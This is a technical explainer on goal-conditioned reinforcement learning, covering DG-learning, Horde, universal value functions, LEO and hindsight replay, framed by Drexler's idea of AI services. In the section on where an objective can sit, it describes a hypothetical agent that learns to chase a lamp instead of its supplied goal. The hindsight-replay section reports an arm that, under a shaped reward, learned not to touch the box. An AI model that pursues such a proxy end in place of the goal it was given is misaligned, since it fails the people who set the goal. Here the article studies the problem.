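# Goal-conditioned policies and fixed-objective agents in reinforcement learning

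## Fixed objectives, supplied goals and the idea of an AI service

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for its actions, and adjusts its behavior to raise later scores. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. In most of this work, the score measures success at one fixed objective, such as winning a particular game or keeping a particular robot upright. The designer chooses the objective before training begins, and the finished system has no input through which a user could give it a different one.

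A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as one of its inputs. Its designers train it on many goals, and its user supplies one for each task. The idea goes back at least to an algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling published in 1993. Such a policy resembles what AI safety researchers call an AI service, a system that carries out a bounded task chosen by its user. Whether the two have more in common than a user-supplied goal depends on how training works and what happens between tasks.

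### A corridor with five cells

An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right. Murphy (2025) works through a corridor of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field.

The state, s, is the cell the agent occupies, and the action, a, is the move it makes. The policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. After each action, the reward function gives the agent a numerical reward, r, which here is 1 for a step into cell 5 and 0 for any other step. Each run, called an episode, starts in cell 3 and ends when the agent enters cell 1 or cell 5.

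The return adds up the rewards of an episode, and shrinks each one by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 3 to cell 5 gets no reward on its first step and a reward of 1 on its second, so its return is 0.9. If it first steps left to cell 2 and then walks right, the reward arrives on the fourth step and the return drops to 0.729. The value function, V, gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows a given policy. For the policy that always walks right, the values are 0.81 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4. Many learning algorithms estimate such values and then choose the step with the highest expected return.

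The designer chooses the discount factor γ, which is part of the objective and affects which actions the agent prefers. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so an agent in cell 3 has no reason to prefer either direction. It also has no reason to prefer one at γ = 1, because a detour does not reduce the return and the agent can always turn back from cell 2. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to an interaction that lasts about two seconds on average.

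When the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process, or MDP. Training in an MDP looks for the policy with the highest expected return under one reward function r:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E stands for an average over starting states, chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy. In the corridor, the trained policy is to move right from every cell.

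Now someone wants the agent in cell 1. The agent still walks right, because its only input is the number of the cell it stands in, which is still 3. Rewriting the reward function now would change nothing, because the trained policy does not take the reward function as an input. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the general point that rewards shape behaviour during training and play no part in performance afterwards. Anyone who wants the agent in cell 1 has to retrain it, or train a second network and keep both.

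### The goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g alongside the state. Given cell 3 and g = 5 it steps right; given cell 3 and g = 1 it turns round. To train it, the designer needs a reward function that covers every goal, r(s, a, g), which here pays 1 for a step into cell g. At the start of each episode the training program draws a goal from a distribution p(g) and holds it constant until the episode ends. The quantity to maximise becomes the average, over those draws, of the expected return:

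J(π) = E_{g∼p(g)} [ E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ] ]

The same formula, with small changes of notation, appears in *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) and *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Suppose cells 1 and 5 are each the goal half the time. A policy that takes g as input and moves straight to the goal earns 0.9 every time. A policy that always moves right earns 0.9 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.45. No policy without access to g can do better, because every episode takes at least two steps and ends in one of the two end cells, and that cell is the goal only half the time.

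A skewed goal distribution can hide an agent's failures, though. If cell 5 is the goal in 99 episodes out of 100, the policy that always walks right averages 0.891 out of a possible 0.9. A designer who looked only at the average could easily miss that the agent had never learned to turn round. The objective also gives no weight to goals that p(g) leaves out, so researchers test for them separately. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a set-up called zero-shot policy transfer, in which the agent trains on one set of tasks and then faces a second set that has no tasks in common with the first.

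Averaging also counts points equally, whichever goal they were earned on. This does no harm in the corridor, but it can when the rewards come from different sources. Drexler recounts that researchers at the AI company DeepMind, training agents on several Atari games at once, could not simply scale and add the games' scores, and had to keep adjusting them so that each game gave a useful learning signal.

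In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a goal is a yes-or-no test on states, and the agent succeeds when it reaches any state that passes. The test may cover only part of the state, such as horizontal position but not height. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) sets the reward to 0 when the agent is within a small distance of the goal and to −1 otherwise. Murphy notes that if the state is an image and the goal is a sentence, a program can turn both into lists of numbers and use their similarity as the reward.

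Some goals are hard to specify this way. In one of Murphy's examples, it is hard to tell from a single moment of play whether a Minecraft agent has sheared a sheep to obtain wool, so researchers trained a separate model to score a series of video frames against the instruction. The whole approach rests on the reward hypothesis, which claims that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Murphy says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

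### One decision problem after all

The second objective looks like a different kind of thing from the first, a whole family of objectives in place of one. A change of bookkeeping removes the difference. Fold the goal into the state, so that the agent's situation is the pair x = (s, g). A move changes s and leaves g as it was. The starting pair combines a starting cell with a goal from p(g). The reward for acting in situation x is R(x, a) = r(s, a, g). With those definitions the average over goals becomes

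J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(xₜ, aₜ) ]

which is the first formula again, with x in place of s. For the corridor there are six situations in which the agent still has a move to make, and the best policy and its values fit in a small table.

| Cell | Goal is cell 1 | Goal is cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | left, value 1 | right, value 0.81 |
| 3 | left, value 0.9 | right, value 0.9 |
| 4 | left, value 0.81 | right, value 1 |

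Including the goal in the state is standard. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* treats learning with many goals as ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state space S × G. Related work uses contextual MDPs, in which a "context" is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), the context is part of the state and may be the task, the goal or the environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same formalism and lets the context determine the starting state, the dynamics and the reward. Goals are a narrower case. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the multi-goal problem so that only the reward function differs between goals.

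Usage varies on whether the context is visible to the agent. Murphy describes it as a hidden parameter, whereas a goal-conditioned policy must receive its goal as an input. In the corridor, making the goal visible raises the result from 0.45 to 0.9.

A goal-conditioned policy is, mathematically, a fixed-objective agent for a larger problem. Its training maximises one number, whose definition stays the same however many goals the program draws. Conversely, a fixed-objective agent is the special case in which p(g) puts all its weight on a single goal. In the formula, g is no different from any other fact about the surroundings, such as the colour of a wall. It counts as a goal because of two things outside the policy: the reward in training depends on it, and a person or another program chooses it.

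### Where an objective can sit

People speak loosely of "the agent's goal", and the phrase can refer to any of three things that sit in different places.

The training objective J is defined by the reward function, the discount factor and the goal distribution. The training procedure uses J to guide every adjustment to the network, and J is no longer used once training stops.

The supplied goal g is part of the input, so a user can change it from one task to the next without changing the network.

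The last is the end, if any, that the trained network has learned to pursue, which its behaviour across many situations would reveal. This end is encoded in the learned weights. Nobody writes it down, and neither the formula for J nor the value of g determines it.

A definition in *Autotelic Agents* helps show how the three can differ. It defines a goal as a compact code that represents the goal, paired with a function that scores how far the agent has achieved it. The policy receives the code, while the scoring function stays in the training program. During training, each code is always paired with its function, and developers hope the network will learn to treat the code as representing the outcome the function rewards. After training, only the code is used, so the scoring function can no longer correct the network if it learned some other connection.

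Suppose that in every training episode in the corridor, a lamp visible to the agent hangs over the goal cell. A network might then learn to walk towards the lamp and ignore g. Starting from cell 3, it would earn 0.9 every time, the highest possible average, so its training scores would not distinguish it from a network that uses g. If the lamp then hangs over cell 5 and the supplied goal is cell 1, the agent walks right. The training objective is unchanged and the supplied goal is correct, but the agent is pursuing the lamp.

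Only the supplied goal g is guaranteed to change with the task, because the user sets it for each task. The training objective stays the same. The end the agent pursues may follow g faithfully, follow it only for familiar goals, or include something that persists whatever g is.

Drexler treats developers, the reinforcement learning system and the agents it produces as separate levels, each with its own implementation and implicit goals. In his account, reward guides training but is not something the trained agent values. The separation of levels fairly describes ordinary practice. The point about reward means that an agent does not necessarily seek reward just because training maximised it, but finding out what a particular network did learn takes evidence about that network. Drexler also accepts that designers can merge the levels and that systems driven by reinforcement learning remain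 potentially dangerous.

### Drexler's services and four conditions

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argues that comprehensive AI services could supply what people want from advanced AI without a single powerful agent. It defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client can be a person or another program. Drexler adds that not every action is a service. An autonomous system might act for no external client, and the language of goals and utility functions would then suit it better.

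Translation is Drexler's standard example. A translation system maps one string of text to another, and however much it knows about history or chemistry, it has no goal beyond translating the text it is given. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes a future Google Translate that handles complicated multilingual puns and is still just a translation app. A car that drives to a destination the user selects is closer to a goal-conditioned policy, because the destination is effectively a supplied goal. The car steers using very capable models of the road and of human approval.

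Drexler wrote his 2019 report before large language models had come to dominate the field. Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that its abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is more critical. It argues that the report neglected foundation models, large networks that developers train once and apply to many tasks, and left readers picturing a separate model trained from scratch for each task in the economy. A goal-conditioned policy is like a foundation model in that one network handles many tasks. Because those tasks are not divided between separate systems, something else has to keep them apart.

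The definition and examples in the 2019 report support four conditions for calling a system a service, though the report doesn't list them. Each condition has a counterpart in reinforcement learning.

1. The end comes from outside. Someone other than the policy chooses g, and the policy acts on that choice. In the standard multi-goal problem, according to *Autotelic Agents*, engineers define the set of goals in advance and the experimenter sets them. An agent that invents its own goals fails this condition, however reliably it reaches them.

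2. The task is bounded. Services, Drexler writes, typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and he would also have developers circumscribe the scope of action and the permissible side effects. A limit on the length of an episode takes care of time and little else. A reward of 1 for reaching cell g attaches no cost to what the agent disturbs on the way, so the remaining bounds have to come from extra terms in the reward or from limits on what the agent can touch.

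3. Pursuit stops when the task is done. This is the job of the termination condition. *A tale of two goals* (2025) lets the set of terminal states depend on the goal, and contrasts a maze, where arrival ends the task, with a balancing pole, which must stay upright until the episode runs out. In neither case does the stopping happen inside π(a | s, g), which returns an action for any state and goal it receives. The environment ends the episode in training, and in use an operator or a surrounding program has to do the same.

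4. No end carries over to the next task. Drexler's model here is a fixed copy of a system, without memory, that handles a series of problems blind to its own history. Training by episodes comes close to this, with a new goal for each episode, an environment that returns to its start and, as Murphy notes, an agent that typically resets its internal state too. Carry-over can still enter through memory that the system keeps between tasks, or through further training on what happened in earlier ones. It can also come from a persistent goal in the weights, and clearing the memory would leave that in place.

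## Value functions that take the goal as an input

In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) proposed DG-learning ("distance to goal"), an algorithm for agents whose goals change. A follow-up paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the "taskable delivery robot" as a common example of the problem. Such a robot finishes one errand in an office and then receives the next, usually to a different room. DG-learning stores distances in a table indexed partly by the goal, and it uses no neural network or reward function.

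### A table of distances

Each entry, DG(s, a, g), is the expected number of steps from situation s to situation g if the robot begins with action a and takes the best actions after that. The entries depend on one another:

DG(s, a, g) = 0 if s = g

DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) min_{a′} DG(s′, a′, g) otherwise

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the robot from s to s′. The first action counts as one step, and the sum adds the expected remaining distance, assuming the robot picks the shortest option from whichever s′ it reaches. To use the table, the robot looks up the entries for its current situation and the requested goal, and takes the action with the smallest entry.

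In the five-cell corridor, any cell can now be a destination, so the run no longer ends automatically at cell 1 or cell 5. A move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. From cell 3, a step right puts the agent in cell 4, which is one step from cell 5 and three steps from cell 1. Counting that step, the entries for going right are 2 for cell 5 and 4 for cell 1.

| First move | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | To cell 3 | To cell 4 | To cell 5 |
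|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Right from cell 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Left from cell 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right from cell 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The full table has 50 entries, one for each combination of five cells, two moves and five goals. Together they specify how to get from any cell to any other, without ranking one destination above another. Whoever names the goal chooses the destination. The table favours short routes equally for every goal, and nothing else about a route affects the entries. A path across a freshly mopped floor counts the same as any other path of that length.

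The discounted values from the earlier corridor example contain the same information in another form. With a reward of 1 for entering the goal, a goal k steps away has the value γ^(k−1), so cell 3 has the value 0.9 when the goal is cell 5, two steps away. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, γ raised to the distance, and points out that in a deterministic environment, learning the best values is equivalent to learning the shortest distances.

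When moves can fail, the two measures sometimes rank routes differently. Suppose one route always takes 5 steps and another takes either 1 or 10, with equal probability. The first has the lower average, 5 steps against 5.5, so DG-learning chooses it. With γ = 0.9, the second has the higher discounted value, 0.69 against 0.66, because each further step of delay reduces the value by less than the one before.

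### Learning about every goal from one move

At first the robot does not know where its actions lead. It can start with every entry at 0 and correct the table after each move:

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α (1 + min_{a′} DG(s′, a′, g))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. Suppose the agent is heading for cell 5 and steps from cell 3 to cell 4, whose entries are already correct. With α = 1, the entry for moving right from cell 3 when the goal is cell 5 becomes 1 + 1 = 2.

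That step also provides information about the other goals. Where the agent landed depends on s and a, and the goal only determines which entry the program corrects. Kaelbling describes the goal as "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes" in this calculation. The program can therefore repeat the correction for every possible g, a method called all-goals updating. The single step to cell 4 then also sets the entries for cells 1, 2 and 4 to 4, 3 and 1 respectively, although none of those cells was the agent's goal. The extra corrections help when the goal changes, though Kaelbling notes that they do nothing for the current one.

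All-goals updating also reduces the harm from a skewed goal distribution. Even if cell 1 is rarely the goal, the agent learns something about reaching it from every move, provided the agent sometimes goes left.

Kaelbling reports that DG-learning with all-goals updating needed an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning, the standard algorithm of the time, which stores an expected discounted return for each state and action. Kaelbling's master's student Rachita Ashar repeated the comparison in a thesis also called *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (Ashar, 1994). Ashar used a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent reached the intended square only one time in five and otherwise landed in one of the four squares around that square. For Q-learning, Ashar made the goal part of the state.

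When the goal changed randomly after each success, the DG-learner took about 14 steps per goal, averaged over ten runs, compared with about 187 for the Q-learner and about 10 for an optimal agent. When the goal never changed, Ashar found no significant difference between the two algorithms. This suggests that the DG-learner's advantage came from using each move to update its values for all the goals, and that counting steps instead of using discounted rewards contributed little. A Q-learner that also updated all the goals after each move would probably have closed most of the gap.

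Ashar also observed that when every situation can be a goal, the algorithm implicitly learns a model of the world. Each step then takes time proportional to |S||A|, the number of situations times the number of actions, and the table needs |S|²|A| entries. A grid of 100 squares with four moves needs 40,000 entries, and a grid of 10,000 squares needs 400 million.

Kaelbling's remedy was a set of landmarks. The robot stores exact distances only within its own region and to neighbouring landmarks, and it heads for a distant goal by aiming at one landmark after another. Each time it enters a new region, it switches to the next landmark, usually before reaching the previous one. The algorithm therefore picks its own temporary goals on the way to a destination that someone else supplied. With a well-chosen number of landmarks, memory use grows as |S|^(4/3)|A|.

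In Kaelbling's test, the landmark version ran more than three times as fast as the full table and learned sooner, but ended with slightly longer paths. In Ashar's results, the full table did better throughout on a 10-by-10 grid, and the landmark version had an early lead only on a 20-by-20 grid.

Another shortcut uses the triangle inequality: the distance from s to g is never more than the distance from s to some other state w plus the distance from w to g. In the corridor, an agent that knows the two steps from cell 1 to cell 3 and the two from cell 3 to cell 5 can work out a four-step route without ever having walked it. *Transitive RL* (2025), which credits Kaelbling with the inequality, uses it to learn from recorded data by joining short routes into long ones. If values are γ raised to the distance, the sum of distances becomes a product, and the update is

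V(s, g) ← max_w V(s, w) · V(w, g)

The method aims to avoid a weakness of learning from the total return of whole attempts, which is that these returns vary more as tasks get longer. This form of the inequality assumes a deterministic environment.

### Horde: a separate learner for each goal

A table needs a separate row for each situation, and a robot with light, heat and distance sensors rarely gets exactly the same readings twice. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave a physical robot many small learners, called demons. Each demon estimates one value function from features of the sensor readings. Four functions define what it estimates: a policy, a reward for each step, a rule for when to stop counting, and a reward for the state in which counting stops. Sutton and colleagues call the last three "pseudo" functions because they don't have to match any reward or ending in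 the robot's actual task.

Horde treats the discount factor as a chance of continuing, and lets that chance depend on the state. The chance of stopping on arrival in state s is 1 − γ(s), so a demon always stops counting where γ(s) = 0, though events in the world continue. In one of the paper's examples, a demon might count until the halfway point of a race or, for the racer's spouse, until the racer comes home for dinner.

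One demon on the robot predicted the time to a collision, measured as the number of steps the robot would drive forward before its front proximity sensor passed a threshold. This prediction resembles an entry in Kaelbling's table with the obstacle as the goal, except that it is for a robot that keeps driving forward, whether or not that is the shortest way.

Other demons learned to control the robot. A robot can follow only one policy at a time, so most demons must learn from actions that another policy chose, which is called off-policy learning. Sutton and colleagues let the robot spin left, spin right or stop at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each. From this experience, eight demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor, and all came close to the best possible performance.

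A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps to reach a similar level, so training eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. Learning in parallel halved the time on the robot, and the reduction would be greater with more demons because they all learn from the same experience.

In another experiment, the robot wandered at random for about eight and a half hours around a pen with a bright lamp on one side. A demon learned from the recording how to maximise the front light sensor's reading. When the researchers put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the lamp, and gave this demon control, the robot typically turned at once and drove to the light.

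These controllers had no goal state at which to stop. The eight spinning demons used a constant γ of 0.98, which corresponds to an average horizon of 50 steps, or about five seconds. The horizon affected which actions scored well, but it did not make the robot stop. The policy that maximised wheel speed kept the robot spinning until the researchers ended each test after 250 steps. A Horde user would have to set a similar limit.

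A collection like this also handles new goals badly. Each demon has its own weights, so a new goal requires training a new demon, even when the goal differs only slightly from an old one.

### One function for states and goals

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection with one function, V(s, g; θ), which takes both the state and the goal as inputs, where θ is the weights of a neural network. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, as nearby states do, so a network trained on some goals has a basis for estimating the values of others.

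For each goal they define a pseudo-reward R_g and a pseudo-discount γ_g. When goals are states, the pseudo-reward is 1 for entering g and 0 otherwise. The pseudo-discount is 0 at g and equal to the environment's ordinary discount everywhere else. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q_g(s, a) = E[ R_g(s, a, s′) + γ_g(s′) V_g(s′) ]

The first term is the reward for the next step, and the second covers everything after it. The second term becomes 0 when the agent reaches g, so no later event can add to the value of getting there.

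This makes the pseudo-discount a termination condition, but only inside the value calculation. It removes any credit for staying at the goal after arrival, but it does not stop the agent. In the corridor with cell 3 as the goal, the agent has no action for standing still, so unless something stops it on arrival, it steps into a neighbouring cell and back, over and over. Schaul and colleagues suggest packaging each goal as a routine that follows the values and ends on reaching g. The program around the value function has to end the routine.

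#### Learning two sets of coordinates

The network can take the state and goal together as one long input. Schaul and colleagues got better results from two separate networks. One turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and the other turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). Researchers call such lists embeddings. A simple operation combines them into a value, for instance by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products:

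V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

Training has two stages. The first arranges the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and finds a list of numbers for every row and column so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list reproduces the entry where they meet. This method, matrix factorisation, works even when many entries are missing, but it treats states and goals only as labels. The second stage trains φ to produce the right list from a description of the state, and ψ to do the same for the goal. ψ can then produce a list for a goal that had no column in the table.

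Factorisation can fill in a missing value in the corridor. Suppose the value from cell 3 is 1 for goal 4 and 0.9 for goal 5, and the value from cell 2 is 0.9 for goal 4 but unmeasured for goal 5.

| | Goal is cell 4 | Goal is cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From cell 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| From cell 2 | 0.9 | ? |

If one number for each row and one for each column are enough, the second row must be 0.9 times the first. The missing value is then 0.81, which is correct for a goal three steps away. One number is enough here because both goals lie to the right of both cells. With goals on either side, each row and column needs more than one number.

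On a small grid world with two rooms, the two-stage method was about ten times as fast as training the whole network directly on the values. In another test, short lists were enough for near-optimal behaviour, although longer ones kept improving the accuracy of the values. An agent only needs to rank its available actions correctly, which it can do even when the values are somewhat inaccurate.

#### Goals that the network had not seen

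In the first experiments, the researchers supplied correct values for the training goals. They scored behaviour by "policy quality", a scale on which random moves get 0% and the best possible policy gets 100%. When a random half of the states in a one-room world served as training goals, the network reached a useful policy quality on the other half. Most of these new goals were close to training goals.

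A harder test used a four-room maze, with all the training goals in three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24%, plus or minus 8, which was well above random movement but far from reliable. Training had already included starting positions in the fourth room, and the two networks could share their early layers, so some of what they learned about the room as a location carried over to the room as a destination.

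A network that had already learned some goals needed much less training to learn new ones. In a three-room world, a network with embeddings from earlier goals performed well on the test goals after about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for a network trained from scratch.

Schaul and colleagues then stopped supplying the values. In the Atari game Ms Pacman, they treated eating each pellet as a separate goal, identified by the pellet's position on the screen, and trained a Horde of 150 demons directly on the game's images. They built the universal function from only 29 of these demons and tested it on five pellets outside that group. Its maps of predicted value looked much like those of the demons trained on those pellets. The researchers compared the maps by eye and reported only a preliminary impression that the quality of the policies in actual play was "decent".

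They also trained the universal function without any demons, by correcting its estimates from randomly chosen pairs of moves and goals. This training was prone to instability, so they set the value to γ raised to the distance between the two embeddings, which builds Kaelbling's idea of distance into the network. In a two-room world, the function generalised well after training on about a quarter of the possible pairs of states and goals, although its policy quality stayed below 100%.

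Schaul and colleagues write that they will "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". In most of their experiments the goals are states, and in Ms Pacman the researchers defined the goals by hand. The goals come from outside the agent, as they must if the agent is to serve someone else, only because the experimenters set them up that way.

### All goals at once in a neural network

Training the universal function on every goal after every move requires running the network once per goal. This is slow with hundreds of goals, so researchers mostly used one or a few. From 2017 the usual choice was hindsight relabelling, which reuses a failed attempt as a training example for a state the agent did reach. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* says this gain in efficiency is arguably an important reason for the recent interest in goal-conditioned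 methods.

Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018), in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to update the values for every goal in one pass. Their network, Q-map, takes an image of the current state as input, without any goal. It outputs one map for each action, and each position on a map holds the value of that action for reaching the corresponding place on the screen. To send the agent to a place, a user picks the action with the highest value there.

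Pardo and colleagues trained the network on all possible moves in 2,317 random mazes and tested it on ten new ones. It chose the correct first move for 99% of the pairs of starting point and reachable goal. A network that took the goal as an input did much worse with the same training data. It had learned that nearby places are easier to reach but had not learned to account for the walls.

Q-map works for goals that are positions on a screen. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, extended the approach to any finite list of goals, and called the method LEO. For each state the network outputs a value for every action and every goal. After a move from s to s′, training reduces the error

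L = ( R(s′) + γ max_{a′} Q(a′ | s′) − Q(a | s) )²

for all goals together. R and Q are lists here, with one number per goal, and the maximum applies to each goal separately. The formula makes no reference to the goal that the agent was pursuing when it made the move. It is Kaelbling's all-goals update, with discounted rewards in place of step counts and a shared network in place of the table.

Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a survival and dungeon-exploration game that generates a new world for every episode. They wrote 512 goals, such as holding a certain number of pieces of wood, standing next to a particular creature or reaching a certain level of the dungeon. Some goals exclude each other, since an agent cannot hold exactly four and exactly five pieces of wood at once. LEO learns values for both goals, and the goal the user supplies determines which values guide the agent.

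When the agent reached a goal in training, the program gave it a new one without resetting the world. A pseudo-termination marked the change, so rewards for the new goal did not count towards the value of the old one. The program chose new goals at random from those that earlier attempts had achieved, even by accident.

Learning about all 512 goals made training only 34% slower than learning about one. Relabelling every move separately for every goal would have been 264 times slower than LEO. On the full game, LEO clearly outperformed the same learning algorithm updated only for the supplied goal, and it also outperformed the version with hindsight relabelling. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, LEO did worse than both hindsight relabelling and PPO, a widely used algorithm that learned only from the supplied goal.

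When agents trained on random selections from the full list of goals, PPO's average success fell steadily as the selection grew, while LEO's levelled off above about 150 goals. A longer list still helped PPO with some individual goals. For example, it learned to make a stone pickaxe more often, probably because other goals led it through useful intermediate steps.

LEO often performed worse than the other methods on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network's structure, which requires it to compute values for all 512 goals before one is selected. A network that takes the goal as an input can use all its computation for that goal. They therefore trained one network of each kind on the same experience, a combination called Dual LEO.

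In one version of Dual LEO, the agent chose its actions from a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. Until the goal-input network has trained on successful examples of a goal, its values for that goal stay near zero, so LEO's values determine the agent's actions. For example, LEO learned a rough way to collect coal early on, and its successes gave the goal-input network examples to learn from. The goal-input network then became much better at collecting coal, which it never learned to do when trained alone. A second version, which used PPO for the acting network, had the best average results on both versions of the game.

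The researchers also tested LEO on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot's destination can be any point on the floor, so they divided the floor into a grid and treated each grid point as a goal. LEO beat all the alternatives in a small U-shaped maze and roughly matched the best of them in a larger one. Such a grid becomes impractical when a goal takes many numbers to describe. For robots with continuous movements, updating the policy for every goal also cut training speed by about 70%.

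Even with an efficient update, an agent learns little about places it never reaches. After a billion steps in the full game, the weighted-average version of Dual LEO collected one piece of wood nearly every time it was given that goal. It made a stone pickaxe 87% of the time, collected a piece of coal 57% of the time and entered the first dungeon level 20% of the time. Its success rate for an iron pickaxe was zero to two decimal places, as it was for most goals on the list. LEO's training weighted every goal equally, so these differences reflect the goals' difficulty and the agent's experience, not a preference for wood over iron.

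## Learning from missed goals on a robot arm

An agent that gets a reward only on success has almost nothing to learn from until it succeeds. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrated the problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a bit-flipping puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. Every episode has a random starting row, a random goal row and n steps. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each step that doesn't end at the goal.

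The solution is to flip the bits that differ from the goal, but an untrained network has to reach the goal by chance before it gets any useful feedback. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows. An episode visits at most 40 new ones, so the chance of reaching the goal is at most about 1 in 27 billion. In all other episodes every action earns −1, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, a common remedy, don't help because there are far too many rows to visit.

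### Replaying a failure with another goal

The paper compares the agent to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so the player can still learn something from it. Hindsight experience replay, or HER, applies this idea to recorded episodes:

1. The program draws a goal g and a starting state, and the agent acts for one episode, with some randomness in its actions. The program stores each move in a memory called a replay buffer, along with g and the reward for g.
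2. The program picks one or more states that the agent reached and finds a goal g′ that each of them satisfies. It stores the moves again with g′ in place of g, and recalculates the rewards.
3. The program trains the network on random batches from the buffer, which mix original and relabelled moves.

The network takes the goal as an input, like the universal value functions of Schaul and colleagues. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, because the agent was pursuing the original goal g when it took the actions now labeled with a different goal, g′.

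In a three-bit puzzle, an agent starts at 000 and its goal is 110. It flips the first bit, then the third, then the first again, and ends at 001.

| Move | Row before | Row after | Reward if the goal is 110 | Reward if the goal is 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip first bit | 000 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip third bit | 100 | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip first bit | 101 | 001 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, all three rewards are the same. With the goal 001, the last move earns a better reward than the others, so the algorithm can learn that flipping the first bit of 101 leads to 001. The full route was poor, since flipping the third bit alone would have reached 001. Q-learning can correct this as it gathers more experience, because its update assumes the best next action rather than the one the agent took.

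Without relabelling, a neural-network version of Q-learning solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, where the chance of reaching the goal by luck is about 1 in 630 per episode. With relabelling, it easily solved puzzles of up to 50 bits. Fifty bits have more than a quadrillion possible values, so the agent could have seen only a tiny fraction of the goals in training, and the network had to generalise to the rest.

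### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper on three tasks. In pushing, the arm keeps its fingers locked and moves a box to a target on the table. In sliding, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifts the box to a target in the air. An episode counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding.

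The reward was again −1 until the object was close enough to the target. DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the tasks by itself. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. For pick-and-place, the researchers helped by starting half the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

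Taking four or eight random states from later in the same episode as replacement goals worked best, and it was the only method that nearly solved the sliding task. Using more than eight worsened the results because too small a share of the moves in the buffer then had their original goals.

Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode. DDPG with HER did much better than DDPG alone, but it learned more slowly than with varied targets. The researchers therefore recommend training on many goals even when only one matters.

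A designer might instead use a shaped reward, which gives the arm partial credit for getting closer. The researchers tried several rewards based on the distance between object and target, but the arm did not solve any task with them, with or without HER. They suggest this is because maximising such a reward is not the same as finishing within the required distance, and because the reward penalises moving the box the wrong way. In some runs, an arm that could not yet control the box learned not to touch it.

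Finally, the researchers ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. The simulator had always supplied exact positions, so they retrained the policy with random errors of about 1 cm added to those positions, and it then succeeded in all five.

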